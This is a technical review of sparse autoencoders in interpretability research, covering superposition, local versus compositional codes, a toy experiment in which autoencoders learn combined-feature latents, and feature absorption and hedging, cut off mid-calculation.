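# Compositional Features in Sparse Autoencoders: Toy-Model Failures and Evidence from Language Models

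## Features, latents and two ways to encode a combination

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, as a short list of active units. Researchers train SAEs because a language model's own neurons are hard to read. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers hope that each SAE unit will instead match one property that the model represents.

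It is puzzling that SAE units seem to match bundles of properties in a toy model but single properties in language models. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, Anders and colleagues (2024) built a tiny artificial network to represent four properties they had chosen, and their SAEs mostly learned one unit for each pair of properties. Later that year, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom examined two real language models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2b, and found groups of SAE units that fire together and seem to carry a meaning jointly, as units for single properties would.

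### Activations, directions and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers called its activation vector, or activations. In GPT-2 Small this list has 768 entries, so each token is a point in a 768-dimensional space.

A *feature* is a property that the model itself represents. The usual working assumption, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, set out in detail, is that each feature has its own direction in this space. If features 1, 2, 3 and so on are present with strengths $f_1, f_2, f_3, \dots$ and have directions $w_1, w_2, w_3, \dots$, then the activation vector is

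$$x = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + f_3 w_3 + \cdots$$

Most of the strengths are zero on any one token, because most properties are absent from most text. This picture is called the linear representation hypothesis, and some concepts fit it badly.

A space of 768 dimensions has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. *Superposition* means representing more features than the network has dimensions. The features' directions then overlap, so when one feature is active, several inactive ones appear slightly active too. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When all five were active most of the time, the networks represented only the two most important, but when the features were rarely active, the networks represented more than two, with overlapping directions.

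The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a single number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, stores two on/off features. $h$ is 1 when only the first feature is on, −1 when only the second is on, and 0 when neither is. The scheme fails only when both are on, because $h$ is then also 0 and both seem to be absent. If each feature is independently on 1% of the time, that happens on one input in ten thousand. So superposition causes few errors as long as the features that share dimensions rarely occur together.

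### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE tries to undo the packing. It takes in an activation vector, spreads it over a much larger number of units, and rebuilds the original vector from the few units that are active. Up to a change of letters, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, write the two steps as

$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

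The left-hand equation is the encoder. The activation vector $x$ has $n$ entries, the matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ of learned weights has $M$ rows and $n$ columns, and $b_{\text{enc}}$ is a list of $M$ learned offsets. The function $\sigma$ is a nonlinearity that sets most of the results to zero. The output $z$ has $M$ non-negative entries, each the activation of one unit. The number $M$ is the *width* of the SAE. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons.

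The right-hand equation is the decoder. $W_{\text{dec}}$ has $n$ rows and $M$ columns, and its $i$-th column, $d_i$, is the *decoder direction* of unit $i$. The vector $b_{\text{dec}}$ is a constant offset, and $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. The equation expands to $\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \cdots$, which has the same form as the sum of features above. This is the reason to think SAE units might be features.

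It is only a reason for thinking so, and the field now distinguishes the model's features from the units of an SAE, which are called *latents*. Early papers called both "features", which assumed that the two matched. McDougall and colleagues reserve "latent" for what the SAE has learned, and Shi and colleagues do the same because the method has yet to establish that latents match the model's features.

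Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\, S(z)$$

The first term is the squared distance between the activation vector and its reconstruction. In the second term, $S(z)$ measures how far $z$ is from sparse, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of sparsity relative to accuracy. The loss does not depend on meaning or on what the later layers of the language model do with $x$.

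The main types of SAE differ in $\sigma$ and $S$. Suppose four latents receive the values 3.0, 0.9, 0.2 and −1.0 before the nonlinearity.

A ReLU SAE sets negative values to zero and leaves the rest unchanged, so three of the four latents are active. Its penalty is the L1 norm, the sum of all activations. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) explains that this penalty falls when activations get smaller, even if the same latents stay active, so training pushes activations below their proper size. Training can also lower the penalty without making the activations sparser, by shrinking the encoder weights and growing the decoder weights to compensate. The usual way to prevent this is to hold every decoder direction at length 1.

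*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) uses TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest values. With $k = 1$, it keeps only the 3.0. No penalty is necessary, because $k$ fixes the number of active latents in advance.

JumpReLU, which Rajamanoharan and colleagues introduced for SAEs, gives each latent its own threshold. Values below the threshold become zero, and values above it pass through unchanged. If all four thresholds are 0.5, the latents at 3.0 and 0.9 are active and keep those values. The penalty counts active latents, regardless of their strength. The average count per token is the SAE's *L0*. The count doesn't change smoothly as a threshold moves, so the ordinary gradient can't train the thresholds, and the method uses an estimate instead.

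The SAEs that Clarke and colleagues examined were ReLU for GPT-2 Small and JumpReLU for Gemma-2-2b.

### Local and compositional codes

Both sides of the puzzle draw on *Distributed Representations*, a note by Anthropic researcher Chris Olah (2023). Olah borrows an example from the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe, in which a few on/off units have to represent coloured shapes. There are three shapes (circle, triangle, square) and five colours (white, red, green, blue, black).

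A *local code* has one unit for each combination, such as red circle or red square, which makes 3 × 5 = 15 units. A *compositional code* has one unit for each part, which makes 3 + 5 = 8 units, and a red circle switches on both "red" and "circle". With twenty shapes and twenty colours, a local code would need 400 units and a compositional code would need 40.

Olah points out that the local code, though it looks wasteful, can do things the compositional code cannot, such as represent several objects at once. In the local code, a red circle and a blue square switch on two units, one for each object, so the scene is unambiguous. In the compositional code, the same scene switches on the units for red, blue, circle and square, but so does a scene with a blue circle and a red square.

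The local code also lets neurons in the next layer respond to any set of objects. Olah's example is a neuron that fires for black circles and white triangles but not for black triangles or white circles. With a unit for each combination, this neuron needs only a positive weight from each of the two wanted units and zero weight from the others. With a unit for each part, no neuron that sums its weighted inputs and fires above a threshold can do this. If the weights are $b$ (black), $w$ (white), $c$ (circle) and $t$ (triangle), and the threshold is $\theta$, the neuron needs $b + c > \theta$ and $w + t > \theta$, so the four weights must sum to more than $2\theta$. But it also needs $b + t \le \theta$ and $w + c \le \theta$, so the same sum must be at most $2\theta$.

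The compositional code simplifies any task that concerns only one part. A neuron that should respond to every red thing needs one connection instead of the three it needs in the local code, and it will respond correctly to a shape that was never red in training. *Beyond Decodability* (2025), a study of vision models, found that models can generalise to new combinations when their representations are sums of their parts. It also found that some models lack this additive structure and fail on new combinations, even though each part can be read off accurately.

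Olah's note also warns that a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from a weighted sum of activations, can detect a property for which, on Olah's reading, the network has no feature. For example, if a network uses the local code and has no unit for "red", a probe trained to detect red will still succeed, because it can add up the three units for red circles, red triangles and red squares.

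Composition and superposition compete for the same limited set of patterns. A group of $m$ on/off units has $2^m$ patterns. If $n$ features can combine freely, they need $2^n$ patterns, so $m$ units can hold at most $m$ such features. If the features never combine, the same units can hold a number that grows exponentially with $m$. For example, four units have 16 patterns, enough for all 15 coloured shapes. Real models are probably between these two cases, with features that combine only a few at a time.

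### One set of activations, two descriptions

Suppose a language model uses the compositional code. It has a direction for each colour and each shape, and its activation vector on a red circle is $x = w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{circle}}$. An SAE with eight latents, one for each of these directions, can reconstruct every coloured shape exactly. An SAE with fifteen latents can also do this if its decoder directions are the sums, such as $w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{circle}}$ and $w_{\text{red}} + w_{\text{square}}$. Each of these fifteen latents is a *composed latent*, one that stands for a combination of features.

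Both SAEs have zero reconstruction error, so the sparsity term decides between them, and it favours the one with fifteen latents. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the standard account. When colour and shape often occur together, one active latent for "red triangle" can replace two separate ones for "red" and "triangle". Clarke and colleagues trace the bias toward local codes to the L1 penalty, but changing the penalty would not obviously remove it. Under L1, with decoder directions of length 1, the composed latent's penalty is never larger than the separate latents' total, because the length of a sum of two vectors is at most the sum of their lengths. JumpReLU's penalty counts active latents, so it also favours one over two. A TopK SAE has no sparsity penalty, but it allows only $k$ active latents, and a composed latent frees one of them.

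Two pressures favor encoding the parts separately instead. Width is limited, and combinations use it up faster than parts do. Parts also sometimes occur alone. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, imagine someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree" for it. The word works well until the speaker sees a tree with no sidewalk and has to call it a "nosidewalk sidewalktree". Whether parts or combinations are favored depends on the data, and Peng and colleagues note that two features that always occur together cannot be disentangled.

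Eight colour and shape latents can be redescribed as fifteen latents, one for each coloured shape, but no set of eight latents could reproduce fifteen unrelated directions. If colour and shape are additive, the step from red circle to red square must equal the step from blue circle to blue square. If the steps differ, the simple additive account is wrong. If they are equal, both descriptions fit, and the activations alone cannot show which one the model uses. The activations may not even determine the colour and shape directions, because adding the same vector to every colour direction and subtracting it from every shape direction leaves the activation vector for each coloured shape unchanged. A commenter made a related objection to the toy experiment, that the data given to the SAE did not indicate which directions the experimenters regarded as basic, so settling on others was hardly a failure.

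Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* distinguishes features of the activations, which are statistical structure in the vectors, from features of the model, which the model uses in its computations. A commenter on the post applies this distinction to composed features, saying that activations can have compositional structure that the model does not use.

So a claim that latents "act compositionally" can run together three questions that need separate answers:

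1. Does the language model encode the parts as features of its own?
2. Does the SAE have latents that match the parts?
3. Does co-occurrence, meaning that two latents are active on the same token, reveal anything about either?

A model's features and an SAE's latents can easily differ. In the toy experiment, the experimenters put the parts in and the SAE still had no latents for them, though the commenter would dispute that those parts were the real ones. The reverse mismatch also seems possible. A model might use a local code while a narrow SAE, with too few latents for each combination to have its own, learns shared latents that look like parts.

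Shi and colleagues grade claims about features on a six-level scale. They distinguish between reading a property off the activations, recovering the direction the model uses for it, and changing the model's behaviour by intervening on it. A successful probe is near the bottom of the scale and leaves the stronger claims open. Good SAE scores do not settle much either, since *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that three simple baselines matched fully trained SAEs on its evaluations. In the version that Shi and colleagues describe, the directions had barely moved from their random starting points.

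Co-occurrence is further removed from the model than any of these, because it depends on the SAE's latents and the text run through them. Two latents may fire together because the model is adding two parts, or because the things they respond to tend to appear in the same passages. The absence of co-occurrence is just as hard to interpret. An SAE that has learned a perfectly local code will respond to a red circle with a single latent and show no co-occurrence, even if the model represents the red circle by combining "red" and "circle".

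## The toy experiment in which autoencoders learn combinations

In February 2024, Demian Till argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that a sparsity penalty rewards an SAE for giving common combinations of features their own latents, and that some rare features may end up with no latent. Anders and colleagues set out to test this argument in an experiment they published three weeks later.

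### Till's argument

Till imagines a layer with three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, in roughly fixed proportions. Feature 3 is rare. Ideally each feature would get one latent. But the SAE could instead use its latents for "feature 1 alone", "feature 2 alone" and "features 1 and 2 together". An input with both common features then activates one latent instead of two, which lowers the penalty, but no latent is left to reconstruct feature 3. If feature 3 is rare enough and the penalty weight $\lambda$ is high enough, the penalty falls by more than the reconstruction error rises.

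This only works if the two "alone" latents stay silent when both features are present. A commenter asked what encoder could manage that, since feature 1 by itself already points partly in the combined direction. In the replies other readers supplied encoders that do it. For features that are either off (0) or on (1), three latents that compute

$$\text{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2), \qquad \text{ReLU}(f_2 - f_1), \qquad \text{ReLU}(f_1 + f_2 - 1)$$

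are enough. Feature 1 alone gives 1, 0, 0, and the two together give 0, 0, 1. The offset of −1 suits only these strengths, though. If feature 1 occurs alone at strength 2, the combination latent fires as well.

Making the SAE wider might not solve the problem. Till grants that a fourth latent would presumably learn feature 3, as long as features 1 and 2 keep their fixed proportions. If the proportions vary, the extra latent might learn a second mixture of features 1 and 2. A very wide SAE might have room for the individual features as well as their mixtures, but a researcher would then have to pick out the individual features from many combinations with nearly the same meaning.

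Till used this argument to reinterpret a finding by Bricken and colleagues. Their SAE with 512 latents had one latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose. Their SAE with 16,384 latents had two narrower ones, one for "the" in complex analysis and one for "the" in topology and abstract algebra, a pattern called feature splitting. Bricken and colleagues suggested that wider SAEs come closer to the model's real features, which would be more specific still. In Till's account, the model has separate features for "the", for mathematical prose and for each topic, and a wider SAE has room for more of their combinations. Both accounts predict the same latents, so finding more of them can't settle which is right.

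As a remedy, Till proposed a second penalty on decoder directions that are far from perpendicular to each other. It would add up the absolute value of the cosine similarity between decoder directions over all pairs of latents. Cosine similarity is 1 for two directions that coincide, 0 for two that are perpendicular and −1 for two that are opposite. Two combinations that share a part, such as "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics, have similar directions and would therefore increase the penalty. One commenter tried a variant with 8,192 latents on a one-layer language model. The reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, at nearly the same L0. But the model's features were unknown, so nobody could say whether the new latents were closer to them.

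### A network with four known features

Anders and colleagues therefore built a network whose features they knew. Its inputs have four entries, $x_1, x_2, y_1, y_2$. The $x$ features are like colours and the $y$ features are like shapes. Every input in the main experiments has exactly one colour and one shape, and all four pairs are equally common, so each feature is present in half the inputs.

The network is the one that Elhage and colleagues used to study superposition. It squeezes the input $v$ into two numbers, $h = Wv$, and tries to recover all four entries from them with $\hat v = \text{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$. After training, it stored $x_1$ and $x_2$ in opposite directions along one axis, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ in opposite directions along another axis at right angles to the first. Up to rotation and scale, this amounts to

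$$h = (x_1 - x_2,\; y_1 - y_2)$$

The team was surprised that the network used superposition, since these features were not rare. But two colours never occur together here, and neither do two shapes, so the network can store two colours or two shapes as one difference without causing errors.

The SAEs received only the pair of numbers $h$. Their loss was the fraction of $h$ they failed to reconstruct, plus $\lambda$ times the sum of the latents' activations. The team held every decoder direction at length 1. They tried five learning rates, from 0.00003 to 0.003, and five values of $\lambda$, from 0.01 to 1. They trained each SAE on 128 million samples.

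In the plane of $h$, the four features point right, left, up and down along the axes. A latent for a pair such as $x_1$ and $y_1$ points along a diagonal. The experiment therefore tested whether the SAEs' decoder directions would lie on the axes or on the diagonals.

Anders and colleagues first gave both features in an input the same strength, or amplitude, drawn at random between 0 and 1. They show five SAEs trained with a learning rate of 0.0003 and $\lambda = 0.3$. All five strongly favoured off-axis directions, and only one had a latent on a true feature. Changing the learning rate and $\lambda$ did not reliably help.

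The team acknowledged that this dataset was contrived because its inputs were always perfect pairs, so they next drew the two amplitudes independently. They expected this to make pairs less prominent, since an input could now be mostly colour or mostly shape. Instead, the SAEs learned the diagonals more cleanly than before, almost regardless of the settings. With a high learning rate and a low $\lambda$, some SAEs found single features, but other runs with the same settings found diagonals and had a lower loss.

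Finally, they let some inputs contain only one feature. When 75% of inputs had a single feature, each feature appeared alone in 18.75% of the data and each pair appeared in only 6.25%. More of the SAEs found true features, and in some settings the SAE with the lowest loss did so, which had never happened without single-feature inputs. But many still found combinations, with no clear pattern across learning rates or values of $\lambda$. The team also tried 50% but did not show those results.

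### Why Till's remedy failed here

Anders and colleagues tested two versions of the cosine penalty on this network, and neither helped. One averaged the signed cosine similarities. Four directions along the axes form four perpendicular pairs and two opposite pairs, and so do four directions along the diagonals, which are the same arrangement rotated by 45 degrees. A penalty that depends only on the angles between latents therefore has the same value for both arrangements.

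The other version averaged absolute values, as Till had suggested. Some SAEs then reached the same diagonals, but in others two latents collapsed onto one direction. Anders and colleagues explain that this collapse is stable because the penalty increases when either duplicate starts to turn away. Suppose the other two latents are at right angles to the duplicates. Each duplicate's absolute similarities with the other three latents are then 1, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. To reach an unused direction, it must first turn through 45 degrees, where the three absolute similarities are about 0.71 each and add up to 2.12.

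Because the penalty uses absolute values, it also penalizes opposite directions as heavily as identical ones, although the toy network stores its true features in opposite pairs. The test therefore provides little evidence about Till's remedy in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where most directions can be nearly at right angles. Anders and colleagues say that the penalty might still help in other models.

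### What each description costs

Till's argument concerns the training loss, which can be calculated exactly for this network. The calculation below is new, except for the equal-amplitude case, which Lawrence worked out in a comment on the post. It compares four latents on the axes ("parts") with four on the diagonals, assuming decoder directions have length 1 and reconstruction is perfect.

Take an input with $x_1$ at amplitude $a$ and $y_1$ at amplitude $b$. With parts, two latents are active, at $a$ and $b$, so the L1 cost is $a + b$. With diagonals, the latent for "$x_1$ and $y_1$" has activation $(a+b)/\sqrt2$. If $a$ and $b$ differ, a neighbouring diagonal latent makes up the difference with activation $|a-b|/\sqrt2$. The total is

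$$\frac{a+b+|a-b|}{\sqrt 2} = \sqrt2\,\max(a,b)$$

When both amplitudes equal $A$, the sparsity penalty is $2A$ for the parts and $1.41A$ for the diagonals. When the amplitudes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the larger amplitude is 2/3 on average, so the average penalty is 0.94 for the diagonals and 1 for the parts. When the input has a single feature, $b = 0$ and the diagonals have the higher penalty.

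| Input | Parts | Diagonals |
|---|---|---|
| Two features, both at amplitude $A$ | $2A$ | $1.41A$ |
| Two features, independent amplitudes (average) | 1 | 0.94 |
| One feature (average) | 0.5 | 0.71 |

The L1 penalty favours combinations in both of the main experiments, by 29% with equal amplitudes and by only 6% with independent ones. *Sparsity vs. Statistical Independence in Adaptive Signal Representations* (Bénichou and Saito, 2001) described the independent case. It compared all rotations of the axes for two independent numbers, each uniform between −1 and 1, which is how $h$ is distributed here. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees gave the sparsest description, while the original axes gave the least statistical dependence between coordinates.

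When the amplitudes are independent, the sparsity penalty falls because the activations are smaller. The number of active latents does not fall, because almost every input with two features activates two latents under either description. A penalty that counts active latents, such as JumpReLU's, would therefore not favor exact diagonals here, though it would when the amplitudes are equal.

Calling these latents pair detectors is also misleading, because a latent can be active when one of its two features is absent. If $x_1$ has amplitude 0.9 and $y_1$ has 0.3, the latent for "$x_1$ and $y_1$" is active at 0.85, and the latent for "$x_1$ and $y_2$" is active at 0.42 even though the input doesn't contain $y_2$. The second latent's contribution cancels the excess $y_1$ from the first. On this input, the pair latents incur a slightly higher sparsity penalty than latents for the individual features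 would, 1.27 against 1.2. Their penalty is lower only when the weaker feature has at least 41% of the stronger one's amplitude.

Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the inputs are pairs with independent amplitudes and the rest are single features. The average sparsity penalty is $p + 0.5(1-p)$ for the parts and $0.94p + 0.71(1-p)$ for the diagonals, so the diagonals have the lower penalty only if $p$ is above about 78%. In the run with 75% single-feature inputs, $p$ is 25%, so the penalty is 0.63 for the parts and 0.77 for the diagonals. The parts would also have the lower penalty if $p$ were 50%.

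In the 75% run, the L1 penalty favours the true features, so an SAE that ended up on the diagonals failed to find a better solution under its own objective. Training is therefore a more likely cause than the penalty, which Anders and colleagues blamed for their SAEs' combinations. They presented this run as evidence that the problem persists even when the SAE is trained mostly on true features.

The calculation is less reliable at the top of the range of $\lambda$, where reconstruction is far from perfect. With $\lambda = 1$, the best activation for a single feature of amplitude 1 is only about half the correct size. At the bottom of the range, the difference in loss is tiny. The diagonals have a sparsity penalty 0.14 higher before it is multiplied by $\lambda$, so at $\lambda = 0.01$ they add only 0.0014 to the loss, compared with a loss of 1 when reconstruction fails completely. A weak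 incentive can't be the whole explanation, because in the run with independent amplitudes and no single-feature inputs, an incentive less than half as large was enough for nearly all SAEs to learn the diagonals.

### Objections from the comments

Lawrence argued in a comment that the experimenters had misidentified the features in their data. When both amplitudes are equal, every value of $h$ lies on one of the two diagonals, so the SAE learns the directions along which the data vary. When the amplitudes are independent, the data fill a square, and Lawrence similarly claimed that the principal directions are the square's diagonals.

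The principal directions of a dataset are those with the most variance, and by that definition the comment is mistaken. In both datasets the two coordinates of $h$ are uncorrelated and have equal variance, so the variance is the same in every direction and no direction is principal. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) explains that once the variance has been equalised, it determines the underlying components only up to a rotation. The L1 penalty, not the variance, singles out the diagonals. Lawrence also gave this reason, and it holds without the claim about variance.

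In reply to Lawrence, Anders conceded that the real features of the equal-amplitude dataset were not the ones the team had intended, so the SAE was not really learning "composed features". Anders wished the post had gone straight to independent amplitudes. After a month of further attempts, Anders also doubted that two sets of mutually exclusive features were the best way to study the question.

Ali, the commenter who objected that the SAE's data do not show which directions the experimenters had in mind, also noted that the plane of $h$ has infinitely many pairs of perpendicular axes. In Ali's view, an SAE that finds four directions describing the data has succeeded. Ali suggested plotting the SAE's training data to check that they show no trace of the original axes.

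When the amplitudes are equal, the points form an X along the diagonals, so the plot would support Ali, or even Lawrence's stronger claim. When the amplitudes are independent, it would support neither, because the points fill a square whose sides are parallel to the original axes. A method that looks for independent coordinates can therefore find those axes. *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (Forré, 2026) gives the general result that independent sources can be identified, up to order, scale, sign and a constant shift, unless they are Gaussian, in which case a rotation may leave the data unchanged. The data therefore contained the information needed to find the original axes, but the L1 penalty led the SAE to learn other directions.

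The axes can also reasonably be called the network's own features, because the network recovers each entry of its input by reading $h$ along the direction in which it stored that entry, and those directions are the axes. By Apollo Research's distinction, they are features of the model as well as of the activations. The SAE has no access to this readout, which is part of Ali's point.

Till commented on the optimisation. With equal amplitudes, perfectly diagonal latents are best for both reconstruction and sparsity, whatever the value of $\lambda$, yet few settings produced SAEs that came close to them. The objective favoured the wrong solution, and the SAEs were also failing to reach it. Till suspected that with so few dimensions and parameters they were getting stuck in local minima, solutions that no small change improves.

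Anders agreed but could not fully explain it, and called the setup "an extremely pathological case". In preliminary results, larger SAEs trained on larger sets of features got stuck less often. It is still odd that the SAEs found the diagonals more reliably with independent amplitudes than with equal amplitudes, even though the advantage is smaller with independent amplitudes (6% compared with 29%).

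Later theory makes local traps a plausible explanation for the 75% run too. In *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) give a small example with two features and two latents. One latent responds to both features, the other never fires, and the reconstruction is poor, but neither a small change to the encoder alone nor a change to the decoder alone reduces the loss. They prove that such points exist for a wide range of groupings in which one latent responds to several features. They assume that features almost always appear one at a time and include no L1 term, so their analysis does not cover the toy experiment exactly.

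Extending the loss calculation rules out one kind of trap. If all four latents start on the diagonals and turn together, keeping the reconstruction perfect, then with 75% single-feature inputs any small turn lowers the loss, so an SAE could move gradually from the diagonals to the parts. The SAEs that failed must have got stuck in a less orderly arrangement, with latents duplicated, inactive or turned by different angles, or else the penalty was strong enough to spoil the reconstruction.

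The parts, by contrast, can be a local minimum of the L1 penalty without being the global one. If 90% of inputs are pairs with independent amplitudes, the diagonals have the lowest penalty, but a small turn away from the parts raises it. *Unique Sharp Local Minimum in $\ell_1$-minimization Complete Dictionary Learning* (Wang, Wu and Yu, 2019) gives a two-dimensional example of the same thing, in which the true axes are a local minimum but a different pair of axes has a lower penalty. So an SAE may find the right features because training did not reach the global minimum.

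These objections apply least to the experiment with independent amplitudes. In that experiment, the parts are identifiable from the data and the toy network uses them, but the SAEs still learned something else because it gave a slightly lower loss. In the equal-amplitude experiment, the SAE learned a sensible description of its data, and the 75% run is mainly evidence of poor training. None of the three tests the part of Till's argument about rare features that get no latent, because all four features are equally common and four diagonal latents still represent all of them. Till pointed out that seeing this effect would require features of very different frequencies.

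### Why two sets of two is a special case

With two sets of $n$ features each, there are $2n$ parts and $n^2$ combinations. For $n = 2$ both numbers are 4, so an SAE with four latents can represent either every part or every combination. With two sets of ten features, an SAE with 20 latents could represent either every part or at most a fifth of the 100 combinations.

Combinations also become rarer relative to their parts as $n$ grows. If all combinations are equally likely, each part is present in one input in $n$ and each combination in one input in $n^2$. A part is therefore twice as common as a combination at $n = 2$ and ten times as common at $n = 10$. With larger $n$, a latent for a combination can reduce the loss on a smaller share of inputs.

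Individual features are unusually easy to recover from combinations in the small network, because $y_1$ and $y_2$ point in opposite directions. Adding the direction for "$x_1$ and $y_1$" to the direction for "$x_1$ and $y_2$" cancels the shapes and leaves $x_1$. In the exchange with Ali, Anders accepted this but doubted that it would carry over to a language model. Given three latents for "the" in contexts A, B and C, there is no reason to expect the contexts to cancel, and Anders did not know how to recover a feature for "the" from them.

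Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the parts once $n$ is large and each combination is rare. A commenter pointed them to an earlier, much larger toy test at the AI company Conjecture, in which an autoencoder with an L1 penalty had recovered the true features. But the team also asked about two features in a large set that nearly always occur together and almost never with anything else. Having many other possible combinations does not stop an SAE from learning such a pair as one feature, because those combinations hardly appear in the data.

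## How width, sparsity and dependence change synthetic results

Lee Sharkey and colleagues ran the earlier toy test at Conjecture in 2022, when it was still unclear whether an autoencoder could undo superposition. They drew random feature directions, twice as many as the space had dimensions. They made some features much more common than others, added correlations between them, and gave each active feature a random strength. Each feature could therefore occur with many others, unlike the colours and shapes in the two-by-two experiment.

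The team trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on sums of these features. They scored each SAE by finding the decoder direction closest to each true feature and averaging the cosine similarities. The best SAEs recovered nearly all the features, which was slightly surprising because an SAE might have reconstructed the data well with the wrong directions.

Feature recovery depended mainly on the sparsity weight $\lambda$ and was good when $\lambda$ was between about 0.03 and 0.3. Below that range, an SAE could have a low reconstruction error and still miss the features. Width mattered less, since SAEs with one to eight times as many latents as features had almost complete recovery, though the wider ones needed a higher $\lambda$.

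However, this score can't reveal composed latents because it uses only the best-matching latent for each feature. An SAE eight times too wide could have one correct latent for every feature, use the rest for combinations of features, and still score 1.

### Absorption with a parent and a child

David Chanin's toy experiments have far fewer features, so readers can follow every latent. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* starts with four perpendicular features in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. Feature 0 is on in 25% of inputs, and each of the other three is on in 5%. All four fire at strength 1. When the features fire independently, the SAE learns one latent for each.

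Chanin then made feature 1 a child of feature 0, as "dog" is a child of "animal". The child was still on in 5% of inputs, but only when its parent was on. Features 2 and 3 kept their correct latents. The parent's latent activated at 0.99 on an input with only the parent, but did not activate when the child was also present. The child's latent pointed in a direction that combined the two features, and it activated at 1.42 on an input with both.

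This is *feature absorption*, in which a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent encodes its content instead. Researchers had already seen it in SAEs trained on real models, where a latent for "starts with S" did not fire on the token "short". Someone who labelled that latent from the examples that activate it most strongly would not notice the exception.

Absorption lowers the L1 penalty for the same reason that diagonal latents do in the two-by-two experiment. Averaged over all inputs, the penalty for these two features falls from 0.30 to 0.27, and the reconstruction stays perfect. The dependence between the features makes this possible with only four latents, because the child never occurs alone and so doesn't need a latent for that case.

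When Chanin let the parent's strength vary, with a standard deviation of 0.1, absorption became partial. With both features at strength 1, the child's latent fired at 1.37 and the parent's latent at 0.20. The parent's latent fired at 0.10 when the parent's strength was 0.90, and was off when it was 0.75. The child's latent contains parent and child in a fixed ratio. According to Chanin, the parent's latent fires weakly to make up the difference when an input contains more of the parent than that ratio supplies. The two latents then fire together, as they would in a compositional code, but the child's latent already contains most of both features.

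Absorption also occurs when the dependence is imperfect, if $\lambda$ is high enough. Chanin let the child occur without its parent 5% of the time. At $\lambda = 0.005$, the parent's latent still fired at 0.61 when both were present. At $\lambda = 0.02$, it did not fire when both were present, and the child's latent fired at 1.40 with the parent and at 0.70 without it. The SAE then reconstructed a child without its parent as roughly half parent, but such inputs were too rare to add much to the loss.

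Absorption depends on a difference between the encoder and the decoder. To stay inactive when the child feature is present, the parent's latent must subtract the child's direction in the encoder, while its decoder direction remains that of the parent alone. A *tied* SAE can't do this because it uses the same weights for both. With tied weights, Chanin's SAE recovered all four features. It also recovered every feature in a version with ten features in nine dimensions, though its reconstruction was no longer perfect.

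A Matryoshka SAE instead changes the loss so that each of several nested groups of latents must reconstruct the input without the latents outside it. The smallest group has to rely on general latents, which discourages those latents from having exceptions. *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Nabeshima, 2024) reports that this completely avoided absorption in a toy model designed to produce it.

### Spare latents

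In a later experiment, Chanin trained an SAE with eight latents, more than it needed, on four perpendicular features. The features fired independently, each in 20% of inputs. The SAE learned a latent for each feature, a duplicate of one of them, and a composed latent for features 0 and 1. The other two latents never fired. When features 0 and 1 were both present, only the composed latent was active.

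Composed latents can form even when features are independent. Two independent features that are each on 20% of the time are both on in 4% of inputs, and using a spare latent for those inputs lowers the L1 penalty. This SAE would get a perfect score on Conjecture's metric because each feature still has a latent with the right direction, and the composed latent shows up only in the activations.

The same penalty should also favour composed latents for other pairs, but two latents went unused. Training again seems to have missed a solution with lower loss, though this time that favoured the true features.

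A tied SAE with eight latents learned the four features and left the other four latents unused. It also learned the right features when Chanin made one feature the parent of two others. In these small tests, tied weights prevented both composed latents and absorption when there were enough latents.

### Fewer latents than features

Chanin also trained SAEs with five latents on 20 perpendicular features. When the features were independent, both tied and untied SAEs learned clean latents for the five features that contribute most to the reconstruction error and did not represent the other fifteen. A feature's contribution depends on how often it occurs and on the square of its strength.

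Tied weights failed once the features depended on each other. Chanin made feature 12, which had no latent of its own, fire whenever feature 5 or feature 7 did. In the tied SAE, the latents for features 5 and 7 then each included part of feature 12. Each also included a negative component of the other feature, probably because this avoids counting feature 12 twice when both features fire.

*Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls this mixing "hedging" and studies it with two features and a single latent. Feature 1 gets the latent because it is more common. The experiments vary how often feature 2 is on when feature 1 is on and when it is off.

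A short calculation, which is not in the paper, explains the results. Suppose the latent fires at a fixed strength exactly when feature 1 is on. The SAE then has only two possible outputs: the decoder's constant offset when feature 1 is absent, and the offset plus the latent's contribution when it is present. The squared error is lowest if each output contains feature 2 at its average strength over the inputs concerned. The latent supplies the difference, so its best direction is proportional to

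$$w_1 + \big[P(2 \mid 1) - P(2 \mid \text{not } 1)\big]\, w_2$$

where $P(2 \mid 1)$ is the probability that feature 2 is on when feature 1 is on.

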